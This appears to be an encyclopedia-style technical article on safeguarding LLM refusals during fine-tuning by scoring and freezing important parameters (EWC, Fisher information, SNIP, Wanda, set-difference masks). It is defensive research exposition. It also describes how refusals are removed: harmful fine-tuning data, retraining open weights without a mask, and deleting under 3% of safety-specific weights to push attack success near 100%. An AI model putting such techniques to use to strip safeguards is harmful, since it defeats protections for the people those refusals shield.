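# Freezing parameters that matter to other behaviours as a safeguard in fine-tuning

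## What the safeguard is and where it is used

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a new task by training it further on new, usually narrower data. This can also damage behaviours that nobody meant to change, including a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. One proposed safeguard estimates how much each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matters to the behaviours worth keeping, then freezes the important ones or limits how far they can change during fine-tuning.

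Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, documented a typical case of the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, on GSM8K, a collection of harmless grade-school mathematics problems. The share of correct answers on test problems rose from 20% to 33%. They also tested the model on 400 plainly worded harmful requests, drawn from categories where fine-tuned models tend to give unsafe answers. The share that got a fully harmful answer rose from 2.75% before the mathematics training to 11% afterwards. Meta's recommended safety prompt, a standing instruction to answer safely, did not prevent the damage. With that prompt present during both training and testing, the share rose from zero to 18%.

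Newer models show the same weakness. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were weaker after training on GSM8K. The amount of damage depends partly on which problems the training set contains. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) describes selections of 100 GSM8K problems that taught the mathematics about equally well, although one did much less harm than the others.

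### Gradients, forgetting and attack success rate

A language model is a long calculation that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Its parameters, often billions of them, sit mostly in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in the training examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone increases. In the simplest form of training, each step subtracts from every parameter its gradient entry times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient entry of 2, a parameter falls by 0.0002. The loss measures only performance on the training examples, so training on a mathematics problem will change a parameter that helps with long division even if that parameter also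 helps with refusals.

Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead train one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, about 65,000 numbers in all, and add their product to the original. Fixing the original weights does not guarantee that the old behaviour survives, because the model computes with the sum, which training changes. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned a Llama-2-7B themselves and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K with plain LoRA, after which it answered 66% of harmful test requests. A safeguard for LoRA therefore has to constrain what the added matrices do.

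Losing old abilities during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the finding to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990, who trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another. Even a little training on the second set caused drastic forgetting of the first, although researchers had hoped that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Training on the new task moves the parameters towards an optimum for that task, which is probably some way from the old one. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity, and some parameter settings work for both tasks. The safeguard is an attempt to reach one of those settings while training on the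 new data alone.

Researchers disagree about whether lost refusals are forgetting in this sense. Alssum and colleagues treat them that way. Asif and Amiri think generic forgetting doesn't adequately explain them, because in their measurements fine-tuning displaced the particular internal structures that produce refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke refusals with 100 harmless examples and restored them with ten safety examples, which would be surprising if the model had lost all trace of what it had learned. The safeguard doesn't depend on settling this question, but the answer affects which parameters to protect.

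Researchers usually report the damage as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. Studies differ in which responses they count. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, counted every response that lacked the usual refusal phrases. Because the same responses can produce different ASRs under these two rules, comparisons are safest within a single paper.

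### The procedure

The safeguard has five steps. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) carried out all five in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, and their choices serve as the example here.

1. Pick the protected behaviour, the thing the model already does and should keep doing. Kim and colleagues picked the refusal of harmful requests.
2. Collect reference data, the examples that stand for this behaviour. They used harmful prompts paired with safe refusals.
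3. Give each parameter an importance score, an estimate of how much the protected behaviour would suffer if that parameter changed or disappeared. They computed the gradient of the loss on each refusal example, dropped the signs and added up the sizes. A high total means that small changes to the parameter quickly make those refusals more or less likely.
4. Constrain the updates. They froze the highest-scoring share of each layer, 10% in one comparison, and trained everything else on the new task. The list of what may move and what stays frozen is a mask. Other versions let important parameters move at a price, or use projection, which removes from each update the part that lies along protected directions.
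5. Check the result. They measured accuracy on the new task, and ASR on harmful requests in plain form and in versions that three automated attack methods had disguised.

Kim and colleagues added a step before scoring. They rewrote each weight matrix in new coordinates to try to fit the information relevant to safety into fewer entries, then scored and froze those entries. For comparison, they also masked the ordinary parameters.

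In this basic form, the safeguard uses the reference data only to score parameters before the new training starts. Replay, by contrast, mixes examples of the protected behaviour into the new training data. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on accurate scores, because if the scoring missed a parameter, no later example will correct the mistake.

### Who controls the training

Researchers have tried the safeguard in three settings, which differ in who runs the training and in what the new data contain.

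Continual learning is the oldest setting. A developer trains a model on a series of tasks and wants it to retain the earlier ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for this problem, and most methods in this family descend from it. The developer controls every step and the data are ordinary, but the list of things to protect grows with each task. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the setting to an aligned language model that learns one task after another and must stay safe throughout, not only at the end.

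In the opening case, a company customises an existing chat model on harmless data for its own purpose, using its own hardware or a provider's interface. Lyu and colleagues assume that the owner means well, so any damage is accidental, and that an attacker can send requests to the finished model but cannot change its weights. The owner wants the model to keep its refusals and so has good reason to apply a mask.

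In the fine-tuning service that Alssum and colleagues study, the provider aligns the model, runs the training and hosts the result, while the customer uploads the data. That data may include harmful examples, and in their standard test one example in ten is harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that 100 harmful examples were enough to make OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo produce kinds of content that OpenAI's alignment work had suppressed. Harmful data is a harder problem than harmless customisation because it directly rewards the model for answering harmful requests, whereas training on mathematics problems, for example, weakens refusals as a side effect. Training on harmful data can change any parameter that is not frozen to make the model refuse less.

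In all of these settings, the safeguard applies only when the person training the model uses it. A mask is an instruction to the training program, not a property of the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can train them without the mask. The method can keep a careful owner from doing damage by accident, and it can help a provider that keeps the weights on its own machines. It cannot stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model from training away its refusals. A provider's mask would also stop having any effect on further training once the provider gave the tuned weights to the customer.

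### A short history

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, posted their paper on elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in December 2016, though later work usually cites the 2017 journal version. EWC adds a penalty to the loss for moving parameters away from their old values. The researchers compare the penalty to a spring on each parameter, which is stiffer for parameters that matter more to the old task. With this penalty, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks with only modest growth in errors. A single network also learned several Atari games in sequence, though it performed worse than separate networks trained on one game each.

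To find the reason, the original researchers disturbed a game-playing network only in directions that their scores marked as irrelevant. The network played worse, even though it should have been unaffected. They concluded that they were "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that the method greatly reduced forgetting on digit tasks, but the network learned new ones slightly less well.

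Researchers working on language model safety took up the idea in 2024, after the first reports of damage from fine-tuning. That February, Wei and colleagues scored the weights of Llama-2 chat models twice, once for refusals and once for general ability, and identified the roughly 3% of weights that mattered only to refusals. Deleting these weights made the models answer most harmful requests while leaving their general ability largely intact. But freezing them protected refusals only against minor changes to the model, and Wei and colleagues suspect that further training opened new pathways around the frozen weights.

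In later work, Alssum and colleagues tested EWC against other continual-learning methods, including several that keep safety examples available during training. Kim and colleagues still used freezing, but in different coordinates. Asif and Amiri protected the model's hidden states rather than its parameters. Hidden states are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a text.

### Two questions

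The first question in all this work is whether the scores stay valid. A score describes the model at the moment of scoring, but training then changes the model, so a score that was right at the starting parameters can become wrong, or stale. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that protection fixed at the start will fail. Early updates may avoid the directions that matter to safety, but under the conditions the paper describes, the curvature of the new task's loss bends later updates towards those directions. In line with this argument, Guo and colleagues found that after 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity of refusals to one matrix in the final layer had risen about elevenfold. That rise alone does not invalidate a mask, because a mask depends on the ranking of the parameters, which can stay the same when all the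 scores in a layer rise together. The mask stops protecting the right parameters if some that scored low, and were left free to move, become important during training.

A mask holds some parameters constant, but behaviour depends on all of them together. Training can therefore change a behaviour through the unfrozen parameters, an effect known as rerouting, which Wei and colleagues suspected. The scores are also limited by the reference data, since a few hundred refusals of blunt requests poorly represent everything that safety training taught a model. Bach and colleagues object that methods such as EWC aim to prevent the forgetting of learned tasks, which is a different goal from preserving alignment.

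The final test can be just as limited. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the mathematics-trained models from the opening case seemed almost unharmed, with an ASR below 0.5% whether or not the safety prompt was used. Lyu and colleagues then added safety examples to the mathematics data, which brought the ASR close to zero on benchmarks whose requests resembled those examples. They also wrote 100 requests that mixed harmful content with GSM8K-style problems. The original model had resisted nearly all of these, but the fine-tuned model answered many of them, whether or not safety examples had been added to its training data.

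## Scoring how much each parameter matters

The direct way to measure how much a parameter matters is to change it and test the model again, but a model with 7 billion parameters would need 7 billion tests. Importance scores instead use gradients or values computed inside the model to estimate the harm of changing each parameter, usually from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Some of the assumptions behind these estimates fail for behaviours that the model produces with near certainty, such as refusing a bluntly harmful request.

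### The EWC penalty, step by step

Let θ⋆ be a network's parameters when it finishes training on an old task, θ its parameters during later training, and L(θ) its loss on the old task. Ideally, new training would keep L(θ) low, but computing it at every step requires the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore replaced L(θ) with an approximation that they could compute once and store. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) repeats the derivation and states its assumptions.

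The derivation begins by treating the old loss as a quadratic. Close to θ⋆, a smooth loss is roughly a constant plus a slope term plus a curvature term:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ⋆) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ = θ − θ⋆ is the movement, g is the gradient at θ⋆, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves when one parameter moves alone, and the other entries measure how pairs of parameters interact. At a minimum of the old loss, g is zero, so the slope term disappears. This assumes that the old training reached a minimum and that later movement stays small. Kirkpatrick and colleagues defend the second assumption by noting that many parameter settings of a large network perform equally well, so one that suits the new task probably lies near θ⋆.

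It is less clear that a chat model sits at a minimum. Developers train it on several objectives, and refusals collected later as reference data may differ from anything in that training, so the average gradient on them may not be zero. If it isn't, the missing slope term outweighs the curvature term for small movements. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider the zero-gradient assumption unlikely to hold in practice.

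The next step is to replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, multiplied by the number of old examples. The Fisher information needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training code already computes. It also never gives a negative curvature, so moving away from θ⋆ cannot lower the penalty. The two matrices agree if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. Huszár instead assumes that the model predicts the old task almost perfectly.

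Finally, EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. For 7 billion parameters the full matrix would have 49 billion billion entries, while the diagonal has 7 billion. Dropping the rest assumes that the harm from moving one parameter does not depend on how the others move. An adjustable strength λ takes the place of the number of old examples, and the new training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ⋆ᵢ)²

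With λ = 2, moving a parameter with a score of 4 by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the loss. A parameter with a score of 0.01 could move twenty times as far and add the same amount.

The formula also has a probabilistic interpretation. The old data make some parameter values more plausible than others, and EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve around θ⋆ that is narrow for high-scoring parameters. Huszár shows that this interpretation no longer holds from the third task onwards if each task keeps its own penalty, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed. The parameters learned on the second task already reflect the first task's penalty, so penalties around both sets of parameters count the first task's data twice. The version consistent with the interpretation uses a single penalty, centred on the latest parameters, with the Fisher scores of all earlier tasks added together.

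### Exact and empirical Fisher information

For a single parameter, the Fisher information is

Fᵢ = average over inputs x, and over answers y drawn from the model, of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The exact Fisher takes the gradient for every answer the model could give, squares it, and weights it by the model's probability for that answer. The empirical Fisher uses only the answer recorded in the data.

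An example with two possible answers shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that refusing is the right answer and complying the wrong one, and that a single number z, the logit, determines the probability p of refusing through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. The exact score on the logit is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

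and the empirical score is (1 − p)². At p = 0.7 the exact score is 0.21 and the empirical score 0.09. At p = 0.999 they are about 0.001 and 0.000001. To get the score of a parameter further back in the network, multiply the score on the logit by the square of the rate at which that parameter changes the logit.

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed that the empirical Fisher information does not generally capture curvature, which is what the derivation uses the Fisher information for. They also argued that the conditions under which the two versions converge are unlikely in practice.

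Many programs use an even cruder version. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring. Gradients of +3 and −3 then cancel to zero, although their squares add up to 18.

Van de Ven compared the versions on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten kinds of pictures into five successive tasks. With the best λ for each version, EWC reached a final accuracy of 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical and 83.4% with the batched. Without the penalty, the network reached 69.5%. On an easier test with handwritten digits, all versions did about equally well, but the batched Fisher needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A λ copied from another paper can therefore be badly wrong if the two implementations compute the Fisher differently.

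The exact calculation usually takes too much computation for a language model, because there are tens of thousands of possible word pieces at every position. A faster method draws one answer from the model's own probabilities and squares the gradient for that answer. This estimate is right on average, and in van de Ven's test it reached 83.8%, which could not be distinguished from the empirical version's result.

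### Why a firm refusal can score as unimportant

The scores from these formulas fall as the model becomes more certain. Raising the probability of refusal from 0.7 to 0.999 cuts the exact Fisher score about 210-fold and the empirical Fisher score 90,000-fold. In a mixed set of reference data, one refusal at 0.7 would therefore contribute as much to the empirical score as 90,000 refusals at 0.999, if the parameter affected the logit equally in all of them. Kim and colleagues' score, which adds up the sizes of the gradients without squaring them, falls only 300-fold.

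The effect can also distort scores within a single refusal. A model may be almost certain to refuse but give similar probabilities to two polite phrases. Parameters that affect which phrase it uses could then score higher than parameters that affect whether it refuses, and a mask based on those scores would freeze the wrong ones.

A low score describes small movements fairly well, because slightly lowering the logit of a firm refusal hardly changes the probability of refusal. But it understates the effect of larger movements. If training lowers the logit by 7, the probability of refusal falls from 0.999 to about 0.48. The quadratic approximation with the exact curvature predicts that the loss will rise by 0.024, but it rises by 0.74, about thirty times as much.

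Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identified this problem in image classifiers and called it gradient vanishing. Their remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit, but only while computing the scores. In the example with two answers, this changes the empirical score from (1 − p)² to p², so the score now rises with confidence, from 0.49 at p = 0.7 to 0.998 at p = 0.999.

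Liu and Chang trained a network on 50 classes of photographs and then on ten further groups of five classes. Final accuracy over all 100 classes was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with the remedy. They also trained an image-and-text model on four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the first task still fell from 68% to 34% with the remedy, compared with a fall to 19% under ordinary EWC. The comparison may overstate the remedy's benefit, because Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batched calculation.

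Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, reaches the same problem without appealing to curvature. Wiest starts from the constraint that new training should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. For a small parameter change δ, the loss on example n changes by about gₙᵀδ, where gₙ is the gradient on that example. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives a quadratic penalty whose matrix is exactly the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues' objection does not defeat this justification for the empirical Fisher. The derivation also explains the low scores, because examples that the model already fits well have small gradients and contribute little to the average.

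Wiest's alternative constrains the model's output by penalising how far it moves from the set of outputs with the same loss. In practice, this means dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the output. In the example with two answers, this cancels the factor (1 − p)², so hesitant and firm refusals count equally.

To avoid dividing by zero, Wiest adds a small constant to the divisor, set in the main tests to 1% of the median squared gradient. This brings back part of the problem when p varies widely across the reference data. If most examples have p = 0.7, a refusal with p = 0.999 gets only about a thousandth of its full weight, whereas it gets 99% if the other examples are also refusals with p = 0.999.

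The normalised score is also less vulnerable to bad reference data. Wiest trained a small classifier on data with 5% of the labels deliberately wrong. The mislabelled examples made up 78% of the total in the empirical Fisher but only 5% in the normalised version. A few odd examples among the reference refusals could similarly dominate EWC's scores.

The practical gains are modest so far. With settings chosen on separate validation data, normalisation raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On TRACE, a series of language tasks, it did about as well as ordinary EWC. Wiest also tried Liu and Chang's remedy on ImageNet-R, where it scored 56.9%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary EWC. Neither paper tested refusals, so it is not yet known whether correcting the scores would protect them better.

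### What the diagonal leaves out

Even an exact diagonal can give wrong predictions, because it leaves out interactions between parameters. Suppose the old loss is 50(θ₁ + θ₂)², with both parameters starting at zero. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves their sum, and so the loss, at zero. But each parameter has a curvature of 100, so the diagonal approximation predicts a loss of 1. It also predicts 1 if both parameters rise by 0.1, when the true loss is 2.

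This second error grows with the number of parameters. If the loss depends in the same way on the sum of 100 parameters and they all rise by the same amount, the true harm is 100 times the diagonal estimate. Fine-tuning changes many parameters at once, so EWC can give a large coordinated shift only a small penalty. Freezing can instead be too restrictive. In the two-parameter case, a mask that fixes both parameters also prevents harmless changes that the new task might have used.

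One response is to change coordinates. If the coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two parameters, all the importance falls on the sum, and the difference can move freely. This helps explain why Kim and colleagues rewrote the weight matrices before scoring them. Another is to keep some of the interactions. Van de Ven and colleagues point to Kronecker-factored approximations, which represent the interactions within a layer as a product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table of interactions has about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have about 34 million in total, twice the number of weights in the layer.

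Averaging over the reference data also hides how much a parameter matters to rare requests. If a parameter scores 1 on the 1% of requests that involve a rare kind of harm and 0 on all others, its average is 0.01. Wiest acknowledges that this limit applies to any method that compresses an old task into one fixed matrix, including the normalised version.

### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

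*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) scores each parameter by its share of the fall in loss during the original training. If a parameter's gradient is −2 and it moves by +0.01, it lowers the loss by about 0.02. The method, Synaptic Intelligence, adds up these contributions over all training steps and divides the total by the square of the distance the parameter has travelled, plus a small constant. The division turns the total into a measure of curvature. If a parameter moves a distance d to the bottom of a bowl with curvature k, it lowers the loss by ½kd², and dividing by d² leaves half the curvature.

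A company that downloads a finished chat model cannot reconstruct these scores, because they come from the training run itself. Memory Aware Synapses needs only the finished model. It runs the model on reference inputs and measures how fast the squared length of the vector of output probabilities changes as each parameter changes. A parameter's score is the average size of that rate across those inputs. The method needs no labels, so prompts without answers are enough.

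Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed that both scores approximate the square root of the Fisher information. For Synaptic Intelligence, this is an unintended result of how the score is computed. Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. The score multiplies the gradient by a step computed from the same batch, so the noise is multiplied by itself and does not average out. In Benzing's measurements, this error was five to six times as large as the quantity the method was meant to capture. The Adam optimiser also divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The error is then a squared gradient divided by the square root of its average, which is typically close to the square root of the Fisher information.

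Benzing tested this explanation by separating the two parts. Synaptic Intelligence reached 74.4% accuracy on a series of image tasks. It reached 72.5% without the error and 75.1% with the error alone. The method's success therefore seems to come from the error rather than the idea behind the method.

If the model is confident, one answer dominates the Memory Aware Synapses calculation, and a parameter's score is roughly proportional to the average size of its gradient. If the gradients also follow a bell curve around zero, that average is about 0.8 times their root mean square, which is the square root of the Fisher information. The correlation between the score and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on digit tasks and close to 1 on the image tasks.

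Taking a square root doesn't change a ranking, so to the extent that Benzing's result carries over to language models, all three methods should produce much the same mask, and the choice between them matters little for freezing. The choice matters more for a penalty, because the square root reduces a 10,000-fold difference in Fisher scores to a 100-fold difference.

The result also matters for scoring firm refusals. Liu and Chang say that Memory Aware Synapses avoids vanishing gradients, but they analysed a version that uses logits instead of probabilities. Benzing says the original code also appears to use logits. With probabilities, the score on the logit in the refusal example still falls from 0.17 at p = 0.7 to 0.002 at p = 0.999. The logit version avoids this fall but overprotects, because it can give high importance to parameters behind a very negative logit even though the model would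 almost never give the corresponding answer.

### Comparisons with equal and random scores

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found some evidence that Fisher scores identify the parameters that matter. When they added random noise to the parameters of a game-playing network, the noise always did less harm if it fell mainly on low-scoring parameters than if it was spread evenly. In their digit experiments, a penalty that treated all parameters equally kept most of the old skill but left the network unable to learn the new task properly.

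Lubana and colleagues found that much simpler scores could do as well as EWC's or better. They trained small image networks on successive tasks and compared EWC with two crude alternatives, giving every parameter the same score or giving each a random score between 0 and 1. On ten groups of everyday pictures, average accuracy after one pass through the data was 62.5% with EWC, 63.9% with equal scores and 64.0% with random scores. On photographs of flowers, the figures were 41.3%, 59.5% and 58.5% respectively.

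They blame a bias between layers. Fisher scores tend to be much lower in the later layers, where most forgetting happens, so EWC leaves those layers too free to change. Rescaling the scores to equalise their average across layers reduced forgetting. Kim and colleagues' mask avoids this bias because it freezes the same share of each layer, so each parameter is ranked only against others in its own layer. Any study of freezing still needs a random mask of the same size for comparison, since part of the protection may come from training fewer parameters.

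### Scores borrowed from pruning

Pruning shrinks a network by setting some of its weights to zero. Pruning methods choose these weights using scores that estimate how much deleting each one would harm the network. Safety researchers have used the same kind of score to find weights worth protecting. Wei and colleagues used two of these scores, SNIP and Wanda, in their work on Llama-2.

SNIP scores each weight by |w × ∂L/∂w|, averaged over the reference examples. Deleting a weight changes it by −w, so multiplying that change by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss. Like the Fisher information, SNIP gives weights low scores on examples the model answers confidently, because the gradients are small.

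Wanda scores each weight without using gradients, by multiplying the weight's size by the overall size of the input it receives on the reference examples. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 10 scores 5, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 1 scores 2. These scores don't shrink when the model is highly confident, which is an advantage for firm refusals. But Wanda measures only a weight's effect on its layer's immediate output, whether or not that output is related to refusing, so weights that help the model read English will also score highly on harmful requests.

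Activation variance scores a whole input channel of a layer, which is one of the numbers the layer receives from the previous layer. The score is the variance of that number across the reference examples, multiplied by the sum of the squares of the weights that multiply it. A channel that hardly varies gets a low score, because replacing it with a constant would have little effect. The score can miss an important channel when the reference data contain only harmful requests. If a channel has the value 5 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one, it separates the two kinds perfectly, but its variance over the harmful requests is zero. Over an equal mixture of both kinds, its variance is 6.25.

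Ranking weights by the harm from deleting them can give the opposite order from ranking them by the harm from moving them slightly. Suppose one weight has a value of 2 and a curvature of 0.01, and another has a value of 0.01 and a curvature of 10. In the quadratic approximation, deleting the larger weight raises the loss by 0.02, and deleting the smaller one raises it by 0.0005. Moving the larger weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005, and moving the smaller one by the same amount raises it by 0.05. A mask that froze the weight whose deletion does more harm would leave the weight that is more sensitive to small movements free to change.

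Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly and deletes none, so sensitivity to small changes reflects the risk more closely than the effect of deletion does. Deletion scores are easy to check, since a researcher can delete the high-scoring weights and see whether the model stops refusing. But freezing weights that pass this check may still give little protection, as Wei and colleagues found.

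### Computing and memory costs

The table compares the work needed to score a model's parameters once or, for Synaptic Intelligence, to track their scores during the model's original training.

| Score | Computation | Working storage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | One gradient per example for every possible answer | One number per parameter |
| Sampled or empirical Fisher | One gradient per example | One number per parameter |
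| Synaptic Intelligence | A few extra operations per parameter at every training step | A running total and a starting value per parameter |
| Memory Aware Synapses | One gradient per example, without labels | One number per parameter |
| SNIP | One gradient per example | One number per parameter |
| Wanda | One run of the model per example, without gradients | One number per input channel, plus the scores of the layer in progress |
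| Activation variance | One run of the model per example, without gradients | A running mean and variance per input channel |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing one four-byte number per parameter takes 28 gigabytes. EWC must store both the score and the old value of every parameter throughout the new training, which takes 56 gigabytes on top of the model. A mask needs only one bit per parameter, less than a gigabyte in total, and the scores can be discarded once the mask has been made.

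Over a series of tasks, storage also depends on how a method combines its scores. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) ranks the methods by how much information they keep about earlier tasks. The original EWC keeps the most, with a separate penalty for each task. Synaptic Intelligence merges the tasks into one penalty, weighted by how far each parameter moved, and Memory Aware Synapses adds the scores. Huszár's single-penalty version of EWC also keeps storage constant as tasks accumulate.

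Computing the Fisher diagonal typically takes about as much computation as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, according to *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025). The calculation is also awkward, because the formula needs each example's gradient separately, while standard software handles examples in batches. Using fewer examples is an effective way to save time. In van de Ven's picture test, limiting the exact calculation to 500 examples cut total training time from 972 to 668 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.6%.

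Li and colleagues avoid the extra calculation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. This substitute performed about as well as the Fisher diagonal in six settings where researchers use it. It is less suited to protecting refusals specifically, because it reflects all the recent training data rather than a chosen set of reference examples. Developers also rarely publish the average with a model's weights, so a company customising a downloaded model would usually have to compute its own scores.

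## Choosing the reference data and separating safety from general ability

A company that computes its own scores must first choose reference data, and the scores will measure how much each parameter matters only to the behaviour in those data. A parameter can score near zero on refusals of blunt English requests and still matter a great deal for refusals of Thai requests or for answers such as "I don't know".

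Honesty needs its own reference examples. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, after which it more often invented answers to unanswerable ones. But simple classifiers could still identify answerable questions from the model's hidden states, and honest replies returned after only 60 training steps on honesty data. Fine-tuning had apparently damaged the model's ability to express uncertainty but left the underlying information intact. Reference data for honesty should therefore include replies that admit ignorance, because correct answers to factual questions don't involve that ability.

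Refusals in other languages depend only partly on the same neurons as refusals in English. (A neuron here is one row or column of a weight matrix, or the number it produces.) In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reference sets in English and six other languages to identify each language's safety neurons. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the neurons that each of the six languages shared with English raised their average attack success rate (ASR) from 18% to 28%. Switching off each language's full set raised the average across all seven languages, including English, from 16% to 41%. A mask computed from English refusals would probably miss many neurons that support refusals in Thai or Bengali.

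### A safety set and a utility set

Wei and colleagues built two reference sets for Llama-2-7B-chat. For the safety set, they gave the model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench and collected its refusals, keeping another 100 instructions for testing. For the utility set, which represents general ability, they took ordinary instructions and answers from the public dataset Alpaca-Cleaned and removed anything related to safety.

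The safety set had two versions, one with the whole refusal and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The opening strongly influences what follows. The rest of a refusal is mostly ordinary polite prose, so scores over the whole reply partly measure the ability to write such prose.

A reply's opening words are an imperfect sign of whether the model has decided to refuse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They selected neurons by their effect on the probability that a reply starts like a refusal, then silenced them. They counted the remaining refusals both by searching for stock phrases and by asking GPT-4o to judge each reply. In one model, the fall in judged refusals was only 9% as large as the fall in stock phrases, so the model had mostly gone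 on refusing in other words. Freezing neurons selected this way might preserve the wording of refusals without protecting the decision to refuse.

### Set difference

Many weights that score highly on refusals are not specific to safety. A model has to process a request for help with fraud before refusing it, so the weights that do this processing will score highly on both reference sets.

Wei and colleagues separated safety from general ability with a set difference. Within each row of a weight matrix, they listed the top q% of weights by safety score and the top p% by utility score, then removed from the safety list every weight also on the utility list. In a row of 4,096 weights with both cut-offs at 5%, each list has about 205 weights. If 150 appear on both, about 55 remain as safety-only, or 1.3% of the row.

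They tried many combinations of p and q, deleting the safety-only weights each time. In Llama-2-7B-chat, deleting fewer than 3% of all weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%, on plain requests and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on seven general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model.

Deleting the top safety weights without the set difference also ended the refusals, but accuracy fell to about 35%. Random guessing would score about 36% on these multiple-choice tests, so the model had lost almost all the ability they measure. Its high ASR is also hard to interpret, because gibberish contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a successful attack.

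The same pattern appeared when they removed directions instead of single weights, where a direction is a weighted combination of a layer's outputs. Removing just one direction of 4,096, the one that mattered most to refusals, cut accuracy to 38%. They then removed only the part of the top six safety directions that did not overlap with the top 96 utility directions. This raised the ASR on plain requests to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

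Set difference uses a sharp cut-off, so two weights with almost equal utility scores can end up on opposite sides of it. Shi and colleagues used a graded version for honesty. With s_h as a neuron's Fisher score on honesty data and s_t as its score on the new task, they ranked neurons by

s_h × log(s_h / s_t)

A neuron that scores 4 on honesty and 1 on the task gets about 5.5, while one that scores 4 on both gets zero. Comparing honesty with the new task, instead of with general ability, favours neurons that matter little to the new task. Shi and colleagues used the ranking to choose which neurons to restore after fine-tuning, but one could also use it to build a mask.

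In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added exam questions as a third reference set, alongside harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and recorded each neuron's average activity on each set. They dropped any neuron whose average on exam questions was more than halfway from its average on ordinary instructions to its average on harmful requests, because such a neuron also responds strongly to harmless work. For example, a neuron that averages 1 on ordinary instructions, 4 on exam questions and 5 on harmful requests is three-quarters of the way, so it would be dropped.

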